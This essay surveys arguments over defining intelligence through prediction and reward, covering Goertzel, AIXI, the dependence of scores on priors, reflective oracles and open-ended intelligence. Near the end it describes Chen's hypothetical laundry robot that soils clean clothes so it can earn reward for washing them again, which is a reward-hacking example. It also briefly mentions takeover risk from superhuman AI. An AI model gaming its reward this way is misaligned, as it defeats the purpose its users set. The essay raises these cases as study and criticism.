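The laws of physics allow these machines, and *An Experimental Information Gathering and Utilization Systems (IGUS) Robot* (2018) presents a robot meant to demonstrate the idea. Hartle doubts that evolution would produce the unusual ones, because what happens next usually depends on what is nearby and recent. A frog hunting a fly needs to know where the fly is now, not where it was ten seconds ago. He conjectures that all small, localised minds divide time as people do.

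He makes an exception for minds so large that their surroundings change before light can cross them. People cannot separate two flashes less than about a tenth of a second apart. Light travels 30,000 kilometres in that time, over twice the Earth's diameter, so everyone on Earth can share an approximate "now". A machine whose moments were a million times shorter could share a "now" only across about 30 metres. Goertzel may therefore be right that superintelligences would organise time in unfamiliar ways. But each part of the machine would have to use old signals to estimate what distant parts were doing, which would require more prediction.

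*On the Relation between the Psychological and Thermodynamic Arrows of Time* (Mlodinow and Brun, 2013) describes a thought experiment that bears on whether such a mind could know the future as directly as it knows the past. A box has two chambers with a turnstile between them. Most of the particles start on the left, and the turnstile moves one notch whenever a particle passes. Anyone who knows the turnstile's starting position can use its current position to work out the net number of particles that have crossed. The laws of motion work equally well backwards, so someone who knew its final position could work out the net number still to cross. The turnstile therefore seems to hold a record of the future as well as the past.

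Mlodinow and Brun test this by changing the particles slightly. If someone nudges them at the start, they spread out along different paths, and the turnstile still counts correctly. If someone instead nudges them at the end and traces their motion backwards, they almost never return to the left-hand chamber as the original particles would, because that takes an exact arrangement of positions and speeds. A memory has to work for more than one possible history. Mlodinow and Brun conclude that it can record events only in the direction of lower entropy (roughly, less disorder), which people call the past. *Information dynamics and the arrow of time* (2021) points out that the argument does not apply once the particles have spread out evenly, since their motion then has no preferred direction.

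Forecasts in the same box are much less exact than records. If 1,000 particles start on the left, then by Mlodinow and Brun's formula about 250 will be on the right when the imbalance has halved. If the particles move independently, a forecaster who knows the rate perfectly will still typically be off by about 14, while the turnstile gives the exact number.

In *Memory Systems, the Epistemic Arrow of Time, and the Second Law*, Wolpert and Kipper (2024) object that this definition of memory assumes a direction of time, and so overlooks memories that can reveal the future as well as the past. Footprints on a beach can reveal only past events. They are informative because the tide had smoothed the sand beforehand, and smoothing increases total entropy, so it must lie in the past. With computer memory, someone who knows the program and the contents of one part of the memory can work out what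 another part contained earlier or will contain later. Wolpert and Kipper think that human memory is probably of the footprint kind, and that large memories of the computer kind arise only through careful engineering.

An engineered mind might therefore rely on the two-way kind far more than people do, but outside a closed system that kind would soon stop working well. *Modeling the Arrows of Time with Causal Multibaker Maps* compares weather forecasts, which become unreliable after about a week despite enormous computation, with weather records, which can last for millennia. Where the two-way kind succeeds, the mind is working out events it has not yet observed, which is prediction in the sense used in Solomonoff's theory. Goertzel's argument about time is a good reason to expect such a mind's experience to be strange, but only a weak reason to expect prediction to stop mattering.

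### After scarcity

Goertzel also wonders whether pursuing reward is characteristic of "early-stage minds living in a primitive condition of material scarcity", and whether minds with more resources might lose interest in it.

A month earlier, Hutter (2012) had argued in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that scarcity would never end. He imagines a society of software minds that turns more and more matter into computers. There is a best possible computer for a given amount of matter, and the society cannot expand faster than light. He expects its members to quickly use up whatever resources they have. Some problems would still be too large. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter for a computer that plays perfect chess, but probably not perfect Go, and harder games are easy to design.

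Energy is another limit. Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. As Mlodinow and Brun explain, Charles Bennett proved that a computer can in principle avoid erasing anything, but it then needs extra storage. A mind can therefore save energy by using more memory, but memory is also finite. Signal speed would still limit a mind of any size. If a mind filled the galaxy, a question sent to a part 60,000 light years away would take at least 120,000 years to answer.

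These limits rest on well-tested physics, not on guesses about motives. They make it very likely that any superintelligence would face trade-offs, but they do not imply that it would maximise anything. A mind that wanted to preserve one forest and keep a century's supply of energy in reserve would have to budget. Once it had secured both, it would have no use for more, unless it insisted on reducing the risk of failure forever. Settling for a good enough result, which economists call satisficing, is compatible with every limit that Hutter describes.

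Scarcity does create pressure towards consistent preferences, because inconsistency wastes resources. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with Aesop's fox, who jumps for some grapes, fails, and decides they were sour. If a rabbit then offers to fetch the grapes for almost nothing and the fox refuses, he either wasted energy on jumping or is missing a bargain. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved, roughly, that an agent that avoids all such waste behaves as if it had probabilities and a utility function. But the utility function can favour anything, including having just enough, and the theorem does not involve a reward signal.

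Hutter's stronger argument is that if many separate minds compete for limited resources, those that want more resources will tend to get them and spread, until the society consists mainly of them. Goertzel answered a similar argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro in the dialogue with Muehlhauser. He accepted it for a population of distinct, competing AIs, but doubted that the future would look like that. As an alternative, he proposed a "mindplex", a network of minds that are less separate than people but not completely merged.

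Hutter, a co-author of the universal intelligence measure, partly agrees with Goertzel on this point. He had already written that intelligence "would have to be defined quite differently" in a world that contains a single mind, or a society so well regulated that it works like one. He then set those worlds aside and discussed only competitive ones, in which he expected minds to become more and more like AIXI.

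Goertzel argued in the dialogue that limited resources can even count against maximising, because pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation compared with other kinds of intelligent activity. Real minds may therefore be driven partly by processes with no explicit goal, and may drift from one aim to another. He admitted he had no rigorous argument for this. AIXI avoids the problem only because it has unlimited computation. So although limited resources answer Goertzel's point about scarcity, they also make every physical mind differ from AIXI, the ideal he was questioning.

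A reader of the post expected aims to change differently. He argued that people's inborn values are primitive and that learned values gradually replace them. Given unlimited time, he thought, intelligence should become the prevailing value because it is the most useful for everything else. People do sometimes come to love a means for its own sake, as misers love money. But Hutter observes that people seldom disown the desires that evolution gave them, even though they are remarkably flexible in choosing goals. A mind could always value intelligence as a means without making it its ultimate goal.

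As Goertzel suggests, a rich and solitary mind might well not care about accumulating reward. But in a world of trade-offs, an observer can still assess how well a mind achieves whatever it does care about, so his suggestion is weaker as a claim about measurement than as a claim about aims.

### The ocean in Solaris

Goertzel mentions the ocean in Lem's novel *Solaris* in one sentence, as a mind that might make no sense in terms of reward. The ocean covers almost an entire planet. It builds enormous structures that soon dissolve, and it makes living copies of people from the memories of the scientists studying it. After more than a century of research, nobody in the novel knows why it does these things. Characters take the copies for a torture, an accident or a gift. Slawkowska-Rode and Slawkowski-Rode (2021), in *Revisiting Solaris*, count the encounter with radical otherness among the book's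 main themes.

Legg and Hutter would answer that intelligence without a goal is unobservable and has no practical consequences. But the ocean has very large consequences, and the scientists suspect that it is intelligent because of what it does. According to *Sci-fi Astronomy*, a publication of the Italian observatory OAVdA, some people in the story believe that the ocean keeps the planet in a stable orbit around two suns. If so, it is steering the planet, and one could say that it has a goal. But the orbit might be a by-product of something else, just as a person warms a room without meaning to.

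A mind could have a goal that no observer can recognise. Hutter suggests in his own essay that a society of increasing intelligence may come to look like random noise from outside, as a perfectly compressed file does, even though the minds in it have goals and compete fiercely over resources. If outsiders cannot recognise even those goals, their failure to find one in an alien mind is poor evidence that it has none.

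The universal intelligence measure would still give the ocean a score, though probably a low one, because the formula applies to any policy, whether or not the agent cares about reward. A rat that has just eaten may ignore the food at the end of a maze, and an experimenter who looked only at the result would underestimate the rat. Similarly, some of Lem's scientists assume that the ocean would communicate if it could, and begin to call it unintelligent when it does not.

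Legg and Hutter can reply that they set out to define only "the concrete kind" of intelligence, in which an agent actively pursues an objective. But Goertzel was asking what minds might be like, whether or not people could test them.

One weakness of his example is that Lem could give the ocean vast abilities and no apparent aim simply by writing the story that way. In the real world, some process has to produce complex abilities. Evolution builds them when they help organisms reproduce, and engineers build them by training systems to meet some standard. Some standard is therefore involved in making a mind, though the finished mind may not care about it, as Turner argued about reward. The ocean's copies of people also suggest that it has detailed models of them, which would presumably let it predict a good deal, so *Solaris* is a better challenge to reward than to prediction.

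### Evolution, humanity and the internet

Mahoney, who had proposed text compression as a test for AI, replied to an early version of the post that evolution, humanity and the internet all already exceed the human brain "in both knowledge and computing power". He thought none of them, except maybe evolution, could be modelled as a reinforcement learner, and that their intelligence was not related to prediction.

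Knowledge and computing power may not amount to intelligence. Legg and Hutter asked in 2007 whether a library or the internet is intelligent because it contains a lot of knowledge. They thought knowledge has to be usable for some purpose. Hutter also argues that a faster computer is not necessarily more intelligent. On this view, the internet of 2012 was closer to a library than to a mind. A reader of the post similarly objected that any intelligence in the internet depends on predictions in its users' minds. This objection keeps the link between intelligence and prediction, but it places both in the users and leaves open whether the internet as a whole has an intelligence of its own.

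Evolution is a better test, because natural selection has the same mathematical form as learning by Bayes' rule. Suppose two types of animal each make up half of a population, and one leaves three offspring per head while the other leaves one. Each type's new share is its old share multiplied by its number of offspring and divided by the population average, which is two, so the shares become 75% and 25%. After another generation they are 90% and 10%. Bayes' rule updates the probabilities of hypotheses in the same way, but it multiplies each by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the observation instead of by a number of offspring.

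Markets can follow the rule too. Suppose two traders with equal wealth bet on an event. One gives it a 60% chance and the other 20%, and each divides all his money between "yes" and "no" in those proportions. The price of "yes" settles at 40%. If the event happens, the first trader's wealth is multiplied by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and the second's by 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, so they end with 75% and 25% of the money. The first trader's forecasts will then have more influence on the next price.

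| What has a share (50% each at first) | Factor for the first | Factor for the second | Average | New shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types of animal | 3 offspring | 1 offspring | 2 | 75% and 25% |
| Hypotheses | Probability 0.6 | Probability 0.2 | 0.4 | 75% and 25% |
| Traders | Forecast of 60% | Forecast of 20% | 40% | 75% and 25% |

Natural selection can even favor organisms according to their log score. For example, a desert plant might live where 80% of years are wet, and produce some seeds that survive only in wet years and others that survive only in dry ones. If each survivor leaves four seeds, the long-run growth rate is the logarithm of 4 plus the average log score of the seed mixture, treated as a forecast of the weather. A plant that makes 80% wet-year seeds multiplies its numbers by about 2.4 a year, while one that makes half of each kind only doubles them. A plant that makes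 only wet-year seeds dies out in the first dry year, which corresponds to a score of minus infinity. In cases like this, evolution does produce something that works as a prediction, contrary to what Mahoney said.

The resemblance has limits, though. Bayes' rule only shifts weight between hypotheses that a reasoner already has, and a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there. Evolution has produced new traits, such as eyes and wings, through mutations that the formula leaves out. Solomonoff avoids this problem by giving every program some weight in advance, but no population contains every possible organism. An organism's success also often depends on how common its type is. A harmless snake that looks like a venomous one is safer when such mimics are rare, whereas the evidence for a hypothesis doesn't depend on how many people believe it.

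The formula is also too general to be a sign of intelligence. A mixture of two radioactive isotopes obeys it, with each isotope's chance of surviving the next hour taking the place of offspring, and nobody thinks the mixture is learning. The plant's case is more interesting because its seeds carry information about the weather, and its descendants do better as a result.

Reward describes evolution less well than prediction does. An observer can treat the number of offspring as a reward, but nothing in evolution receives that number and chooses the next mutation to raise it.

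Markets are similar. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that if investors expect good news from a company tomorrow, its share price is already high today, and anyone who spots an error can profit by correcting it. The market predicts well but has no reward of its own, only traders whose rewards conflict. Calling the market a predictor also leaves out much of its purpose, such as deciding which companies get money.

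Humanity as a whole also makes predictions. Hartle counts whole cultures among his information-processing systems. He treats a history book as part of a culture's shared model of the world, and cosmologists can predict the future of the universe from a few numbers without going back to every measurement. But people do not share one reward, and Hutter sees no clear sign that decisions become more intelligent as more people take part.

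Other readers of the post thought that even an ordinary agent needs more than prediction and reward. A forecaster who considers ten actions at each of twenty steps faces 10²⁰ possible futures and has to decide which to ignore. These readers called this tree pruning. AIXI can examine every branch, but a mind with finite resources has to prune. Goertzel was thus right that intelligence involves other important concepts, although pruning matters as much to a chess player as to a superintelligence.

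### Who has to prove what

Goertzel's arguments rely on words like "might" and "maybe". They show only that other concepts could turn out to matter more than prediction and reward. He acknowledges this, and says he only meant to question a claim that he thought others were making too confidently.

One reader replied that prediction and reward are "the de facto spine of intelligence" unless someone finds evidence to the contrary. This is a sensible working assumption, since every well-understood example of intelligence involves at least one of them. But the animals and people among those examples all evolved under scarcity, on one planet, so they are a poor guide to Goertzel's question of whether minds would still seek reward without scarcity.

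Goertzel and Muehlhauser had the same dispute in their dialogue. Goertzel gave the example of a machine whose goal is to turn every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He defined intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments, and by that definition the machine could be extremely intelligent. He still felt that the goal was stupid and "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser replied that it was stupid only by the standard of other goals. He defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which doesn't specify an agent's goals. He added that he had merely stipulated this definition and would happily use another or drop the word "intelligence".

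Goertzel then explained that he thought a highly intelligent system would be very unlikely to end up with the Mickey Mouse goal if it interacted freely with the universe and could revise its highest goals as it learned. This is a prediction about how goals develop, and it could be false. It also places part of intelligence in the system's relationship with the world rather than in the system itself, which he recognised is hard to deal with scientifically.

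Goertzel and Muehlhauser each asked the other for a proof. Goertzel would not make confident claims about any system vastly more intelligent than himself, and said Muehlhauser had no rigorous argument that the Mickey Mouse machine was even possible. Muehlhauser conceded that his institute had never published a clear, formal argument for its most alarming view, that a superhuman AI built without a careful theory of its goals would almost certainly destroy humanity. One reader of the dialogue complained that Goertzel's intuitions were too vague to be wrong. Another asked how anyone could treat AIXI as the definition of intelligence without knowing whether machines that approximate it would be intelligent.

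They also disagreed about what theories of ideal reasoning prove. Arguments that rational beliefs must obey the laws of probability assume, among other things, that a reasoner reaches the same estimate by every valid route. Goertzel pointed out that only a mind with unlimited computing power could guarantee this. Muehlhauser answered that finite minds can approximate the ideal, and that science succeeds because it approximates it better than faith or tradition does. Goertzel replied that no theorem shows approximating the ideal to be the best policy when resources are very limited. This is a real gap, because a method that needs little computation can outperform a poor approximation of one that needs a lot.

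The burden of proof depends on the claim. Someone who says that prediction and reward are the most useful tools for thinking about advanced minds needs only to show that the alternatives are worse. That was easy in 2012, when Goertzel told Muehlhauser that he did not yet have a "crisply-formulated alternative". Someone who says that AIXI is the theoretical limit of superintelligence is claiming much more, and needs an argument that does not build prediction and reward into the definition. Goertzel took on his own burden of proof when he later claimed that a theory of intelligence as self-maintenance and self-transformation describes such minds better.

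## 2015 to 2026: whether the definition gives one scale above human level

Legg and Hutter's measure gives every agent a single number and puts AIXI at the top, but the scores depend on the choice of reference machine, which determines how long each environment's program is. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that, depending on the machine, AIXI can score close to the minimum and any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score close to the maximum.

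### How a ranking can flip

A small invented example shows the effect. Suppose only two environments count. Agent A's expected reward is 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, and agent B's is the reverse. For comparison, agent C earns 0.9 in both. On one reference machine, the first environment's program takes 2 bits and the second's takes 6. On another, the lengths are swapped.

| Program lengths | Weights | A's score | B's score | C's score |
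|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 6 bits | 1/4 and 1/64 | 0.227 | 0.039 | 0.239 |
| 6 and 2 bits | 1/64 and 1/4 | 0.039 | 0.227 | 0.239 |

A scores almost six times as high as B on the first machine, and B scores almost six times as high as A on the second, although neither agent has changed.

Changing the machine does little harm to Solomonoff's predictor. If the shortest correct program becomes 4 bits longer, the limit on wrong guesses rises by only 4. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), mathematicians in this field usually treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant because the theorems hold for every machine. In the intelligence measure, however, 4 bits change an environment's weight by a factor of 16. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can have no guarantee like the predictor's. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) finds that a rival measure proposed by the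 AI researcher François Chollet also depends heavily on the chosen programming language.

Agent C comes first on both machines, but across all computable environments no agent has an advantage broad enough to hold on every machine. For any policy and any rival that sometimes does better, Leike and Hutter construct an environment that leads both to a point where they choose differently, then gives the policy the maximum reward forever and the rival nothing. Hutter had counted it in AIXI's favour that no agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some, but the construction shows that this is true of every policy.

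They also prove that a universal prior can give nearly all its weight to any single environment, as long as every other environment keeps some. Together, the two results mean that if two agents ever differ in expected reward, the first ranks higher under one universal prior and the second ranks higher under another.

### A prior that stops AIXI exploring

AIXI uses a universal prior to decide what to do, so a bad choice of prior also affects its behaviour. Leike and Hutter's main example is the "dogmatic prior". For any computable policy, they construct an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's ordinary average over all environments as long as the agent follows the policy. After the first departure, the environment gives zero reward forever.

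In the earlier example with two levers and ten pulls remaining, AIXI tried the right lever first because it expected 5.6 from doing so and 5 from always pulling the left one. Suppose instead that its prior gives 99% of the weight to an environment that punishes anyone who touches the right lever. Trying that lever is then worth only 1% of 5.6, or about 0.06, while the left lever is still worth 5, so AIXI pulls the left lever. The punishing environment and the original one predict the left lever's reward equally well, so pulling it never changes the 99% weight. AIXI would stop following this policy only if the reward it expected from the policy fell to about 1% of the maximum.

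The machine behind this prior can be close to an ordinary one. By Leike and Hutter's figures, it needs only about seven extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. That difference would add at most about seven errors to a predictor's total, but it can prevent AIXI from ever finding out what the second lever does.

Leike and Hutter make AIXI score near the minimum on the original machine by choosing a policy that earns almost as little as possible and giving AIXI a dogmatic prior that makes it follow that policy. Because they discount future rewards, AIXI only has to follow the policy until the remaining rewards hardly count. They can also lower AIXI's score by changing the measure instead, putting 99.9% of the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and an agent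 that starts differently scores at least 0.999. They can give any computable policy nearly the highest possible score by using its dogmatic prior as the measure, because the best possible agent then copies the policy.

AIXI can fail even at prediction. If it earns a reward of 1 for each bit it guesses correctly, a dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than tossing a coin. It does predict well if it maximizes only the next reward, because the prospect of losing later rewards then doesn't affect its choices.

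In 2005, Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI to be "universally optimal". In his 2016 doctoral thesis under Hutter, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike found no optimality result for AIXI that was both non-trivial and independent of the prior. He wrote that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence until someone offers a new argument.

### Natural machines, more data and more exploration

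One reply is to exclude contrived machines. Leike and Hutter agree that theirs are unnatural, but nobody has found a principled test for naturalness. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find one by imagining universal machines that turn into one another at random, with easier imitations more likely. He looked for the share of time that each machine would have in the long run, but found that no stable set of shares exists. Another idea is to accept only machines that can imitate some trusted machine, and be imitated by it, with a short program. That still leaves the question of which machine to trust. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers a partial answer by showing that if some class of machines is especially suited to learning from data, it cannot be one that allows arbitrary weights.

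This reply still has some force, because Leike and Hutter prove only that bad machines exist, and an ordinary programming language would not have a threat about levers built into it. But ordinary languages also differ in how much code they need to describe a given task. A difference of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of code, changes an environment's weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. Excluding the strange machines would remove the worst cases but would not settle how to rank agents with different strengths.

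A second reply is that enough data should overwhelm any prior, which is true for a predictor that only observes. AIXI also acts. It learns to predict the rewards of the policy it is following, but it may never learn what other actions would have earned. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, discuss the same difficulty in statistics, where economists call it an identification problem. Election polls in the United States commonly have response rates below 2%, and calling more people at the same rate gives no information about those who don't answer, just as pulling one lever a million times gives no information about another. Data also can't fix the measure itself, because it weights the environments before any agent has observed anything.

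The third reply is to make the agent explore more. Leike studied Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then picks again. Under the dogmatic prior in the lever example, about one draw in 500 would pick the program in which the right lever gives a reward, and the agent would then pull that lever. Leike proved that the agent's expected reward eventually approaches the best available from its current position, whatever environment it is in and whatever positive weights it started with.

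The qualification "from its current position" matters because it lets a trapped agent count as optimal. Suppose an agent faces two doors, one leading to the maximum reward forever and the other to nothing forever, without knowing which is which. Whichever it opens first, there is a possible world in which it never gets any reward. Once it is trapped, all its actions are equally bad, so it counts as optimal. An agent that must eventually do well in every possible world has to try every door, including those it thinks are probably traps. Where agents can recover from their mistakes, Leike showed that Thompson sampling's average loss per step shrinks to zero, under mild conditions on how the agent discounts future rewards. But no finite stretch of time affects whether an agent meets this standard. An agent could waste a million years and still meet it, so the standard can't replace a scale that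 ranks one superintelligence above another.

### Worlds that contain AIXI

AIXI has another problem that no choice of machine can solve. Its hypotheses include only environments that a program can generate, and no program can generate AIXI's own behaviour. AIXI can therefore model people and ordinary computers, if their behaviour is computable, but it can't model itself or another AIXI.

This matters when two such agents interact. Bayesian predictions are sure to approach the truth if the true world had some weight at the start, a condition that game theorists call a grain of truth. Two AIXIs don't satisfy it, and adding the missing hypothesis doesn't help. If the first agent adds the second's policy to its list of hypotheses, its forecasts change, and its best policy may change too. The second agent must then add this new policy, which may change its own, and so on. To avoid this regress,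 the list must include from the start the agents that will use it.

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues made a repair possible by introducing reflective oracles. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that can consult the same oracle, such as whether a given machine will output 1 with a probability above 50%. It can answer at random, which avoids a paradox when a machine asks about its own output and then does the opposite of what the oracle says. If the oracle says "yes" half the time, that machine outputs 1 exactly half the time, and at exactly 50% either answer is allowed. Leike used such oracles in his thesis to construct a class of environments that includes the agents reasoning about it.

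Leike's agents still treat themselves as separate from the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), which Hutter co-wrote, removes this separation. Each hypothesis is a single program for a whole universe, generating both the agent's actions and its observations, so the agent predicts its own behaviour along with everything else. Its predictor averages over programs that may consult that same predictor, and Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent predictor of this kind exists.

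The repair also changes how the ideal agent behaves. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In classical game theory, defecting is the rational choice, even against an exact copy of oneself. An agent that predicts its own actions can treat its choice as evidence of what its copy will choose, and so may cooperate. Philosophers have long disputed whether this is the right way to decide. Which agent is at the top of the scale therefore depends on a theory of rational choice as well as on a reference machine.

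Meulemans and colleagues list several limits. Their agents are still uncomputable and must all share one oracle, which guarantees in advance that their forecasts of one another will be consistent. With the new predictor, the agents must also share a prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Reflective oracles allow different priors and unlimited planning, but they can assign probability arbitrarily when a program never finishes. It is also an open problem how an agent could safely rewrite its own goals or decision method.

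Dogmatic beliefs may be an even worse problem for an agent that treats its own actions as evidence. An ordinary AIXI can believe that departing from a policy will cause a disaster, so it never departs and never tests the belief. An agent that treats its actions as evidence can also believe that departing would show that it has been in a bad universe all along, and it never tests that belief either.

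### AGI, superintelligence and AIXI on one line

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the measure to place three kinds of system on a continuum of scores. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as capable as a median human at most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), which must outperform tens of thousands of experts, scores much higher. AIXI is the endpoint, which increasingly powerful superintelligences could approach but never reach. Systems that are superhuman in only one field, such as the Go program AlphaGo, do not count as ASI.

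They don't give a score for either threshold and consider it enough that ASI would score much higher than AGI. They also considered defining ASI as a system so capable that adding a large group of people would make almost no difference to its performance. They rejected this partly because it might set a much higher threshold, since people with advanced AI tools could become very capable.

They add that their use of the measure "is not literal" and is meant as a formal basis for asking what happens as the range of tasks grows. They suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the measure to tasks of current and future human interest. But a strict restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, so they also mention a softer version that only changes the tasks' weights.

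Because of this caveat, Leike and Hutter's result does not affect most of their argument. They set the thresholds for AGI and ASI by comparison with people, and testing whether a system outperforms ten thousand experts does not require choosing a reference machine. But AIXI is the endpoint only under the literal measure. A system could become far more useful to people without much improvement in its average score over all computable environments, so progress from AGI to ASI is not necessarily progress towards AIXI.

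AIXI is a learning algorithm, so Genewein and colleagues say the fair comparison is with a language model's architecture and training method, not with a trained model. A trained model should be compared with an AIXI that has received the same data. A specialised system may still outperform AIXI on a particular set of tests. AIXI is guaranteed to overtake it only as the tests become broad enough to approach the full measure.

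Genewein and colleagues acknowledge several shortcomings in the theory. Researchers have had limited success in turning AIXI into practical algorithms, and simple approximations of it need very rapidly growing computation for steady gains. They also list the self-reference problem and cite Meulemans and colleagues as addressing it. They accept that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that must be useful in ours, though restricting the worlds would bring in strong assumptions. They say that the choice of reference machine, often considered irrelevant, may matter in practice. To remedy this, they suggest training predictors on as much data from interesting sources as possible. That would fit the predictor to our world, but whoever picks the sources would still influence the weights.

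### Objections to the weights and to reward

The economists Dominitz and Manski welcome the attempt to define intelligence by how well an agent decides in a wide range of environments, but they object to giving simpler environments more weight. People disagree about what "simple" means, and hypothetical superintelligent machines might too. Even if the meaning were agreed, Dominitz and Manski are "not aware of a serious foundation" for believing that simpler environments or hypotheses are more likely to be true. Scientists find both simplicity and complexity in nature, as when elementary particles make up galaxies and organic molecules make up mammals. Simplicity is better supported in machine learning, where it can help a method generalise beyond its training data, but this does not require the truth to be simple.

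The weights can't all be equal when there are infinitely many environments, but they don't have to halve with each extra bit or start shrinking from the shortest programs. A consistent prior could favour programs of about a million bits over all shorter ones. Legg and Hutter's weighting is therefore one reasonable convention among many, and the objection succeeds against anyone who presents that weighting as a fact about which worlds are likely.

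Dominitz and Manski divide decisions under uncertainty into two steps. The first is to discard any option if another does at least as well in every possible situation and better in at least one. Almost everyone accepts this step. The second is to choose among the remaining options, and they say there is no single best method for doing so. Leike and Hutter's result shows that the first step discards nothing when the options are policies and the situations are all computable environments. The whole ranking, from the worst agent to AIXI, therefore comes from the second step, and so from the weights given to the environments.

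In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) objects to using reward at all. He first argues that it overrates greedy agents. In the Stanford marshmallow experiment, children could eat a treat immediately or wait and get more, and people usually consider waiting more intelligent. If a tester counts reward at each moment, the greedy child scores higher. If the tester counts only the final total, he can't tell whether a child who waited had foresight or was lucky. Neither point seriously weakens Legg and Hutter's measure. It counts reward over an agent's whole life, so in their slide environment the agent that climbs scores higher than the one that rests. It also averages over many environments, so luck in one of them has little effect.

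Chen also imagines a laundry robot that earns reward for cleaning dirty clothes and learns to soil clean ones so it can wash them again. The robot scores well on the measure, but most people would say it has missed the point, though one could equally blame whoever designed the reward. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee behaviour that people would call sensible, which matters if "superintelligence" is taken to imply good judgement.

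His objection about comparing people with machines is harder to answer. In a puzzle game, a machine may pursue only the score, while a person may give up some points to enjoy the game more. The person's lower score then reflects different aims as well as any difference in ability. Comparing the players' internal rewards instead would not help, because nobody knows how to measure a person's or put it on the same scale as a machine's.

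Chen proposes to define intelligence as the ability to predict accurately and to benefit from those predictions. This gives prediction the main role, but "benefit" still needs a standard of success, much as reward did. He also points out that nobody can test an agent in every environment, so any total over a sample will be biased towards the environments the testers included, since those they left out get a weight of zero.

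## 2015 to 2025: intelligence as self-maintenance and self-transformation

In 2012 Goertzel had no clearly formulated alternative to defining intelligence by goals. Three years later he adopted one from Weinbaum and Veitas, two researchers at the Global Brain Institute in Brussels. In *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015), they argued that intelligence is first the process by which agents and their goals form, and only later the skill with which a finished agent pursues a given goal. They meant this to complement Legg and Hutter's definition, which they thought covered one kind of intelligence and missed a more basic one.

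### Four assumptions behind the standard definition

Legg and Hutter's framework starts with a sharp boundary between an agent and its environment. Weinbaum and Veitas object that such boundaries have to form, as when the identical cells of an embryo develop into an organism, and that this process may itself be intelligent. Hutter and his co-authors later made the boundary less sharp by treating agent and world as the output of one program, but they still specified in advance which outputs were the agent's actions.

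The framework also assumes that the environment's rules are fixed. Solomonoff's predictor can only learn more about those rules, and an agent can change the world only in ways they allow. This is less restrictive than it seems, since people have built cities and bred new crops without changing a law of physics. The assumption is a bigger problem when the environment contains other agents whose goals are still forming. Two strangers may find out what they want from each other only by talking. A program could perhaps generate their conversation, but a tester who had to assign rewards before it began would not know what to reward.

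Goals are the third thing the framework takes as given. Legg and Hutter had already conceded that the universe does not provide rewards to particular agents. Weinbaum and Veitas add that defining a goal already defines a problem, and they think general intelligence begins earlier, with working out what the problem is.

Finally, the measure assumes an agent that can already remember, compute and evaluate rewards, and doesn't explain how these abilities arose, although evolution or something like it must have produced them. But a measure need not explain the origin of what it measures. We can time a cheetah without knowing how cheetahs evolved. The omission matters only if the process that produces intelligent agents is itself intelligent. Weinbaum and Veitas believe it is, and say that evolution deserves the name "general intelligence" more than anything else does.

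### Whether a universal goal is absurd

Weinbaum and Veitas argue that it would be absurd to avoid choosing a goal by adopting a "universal goal" that includes all of them, the way the universal prior includes all computable hypotheses. They say any actions that served some of the goals would set back others.

Suppose one goal is to keep a light on and another is to keep it off. An agent satisfies one goal exactly to the extent that it fails the other. If both goals count equally, every policy gets the same score, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action over another.

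Legg and Hutter's measure avoids this problem because it places the agent in one environment at a time, where the agent can learn from the rewards which goal applies. Suppose one environment gives a reward of 1 for each round with the light on, another gives 1 for each round with it off, and each lasts 100 rounds. An agent that always leaves the light on gets 100 in the first and 0 in the second, an average of 50. An agent that starts with the light on and changes its choice after any round without a reward gets 100 and 99, an average of 99.5. The second agent is plainly better at pursuing whichever goal applies, even though the two goals conflict.

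The argument does succeed for an agent that receives no reward signal and has to choose its own goals. Solomonoff's predictor can consider contradictory hypotheses because the data eventually favour some over others. Observations can't favour one goal over another in this way unless something has already settled what counts as good. The universal measure can therefore be used to grade agents on many goals, but it doesn't give an agent a goal to pursue.

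### How a mind takes shape

Weinbaum and Veitas take the idea of individuation from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon. Individuation is the process by which something becomes a distinct individual, and Simondon thought it never quite finishes. Weinbaum and Veitas combine it with sense-making, the process by which a mind comes to divide its world into objects and relations it can deal with.

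A child learning to talk shows both. At first, neither a baby nor her father means anything by "ba". If he happens to hand her a ball after she makes the sound, and this happens again, they may settle into a habit, and "ba" becomes a word without either of them setting out to invent it. Once she can talk, she can want things she could not have wanted before, such as to tell a story or win an argument.

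Weinbaum and Veitas would say that the baby and her father began in disparity, where neither could make sense of the other's signals, and reached coordination. They describe two ways this can happen. Agents can interact more often with those they already understand, as people in a mixed crowd drift towards speakers of their own language. Agents can also change one another's behaviour, as the baby and her father do.

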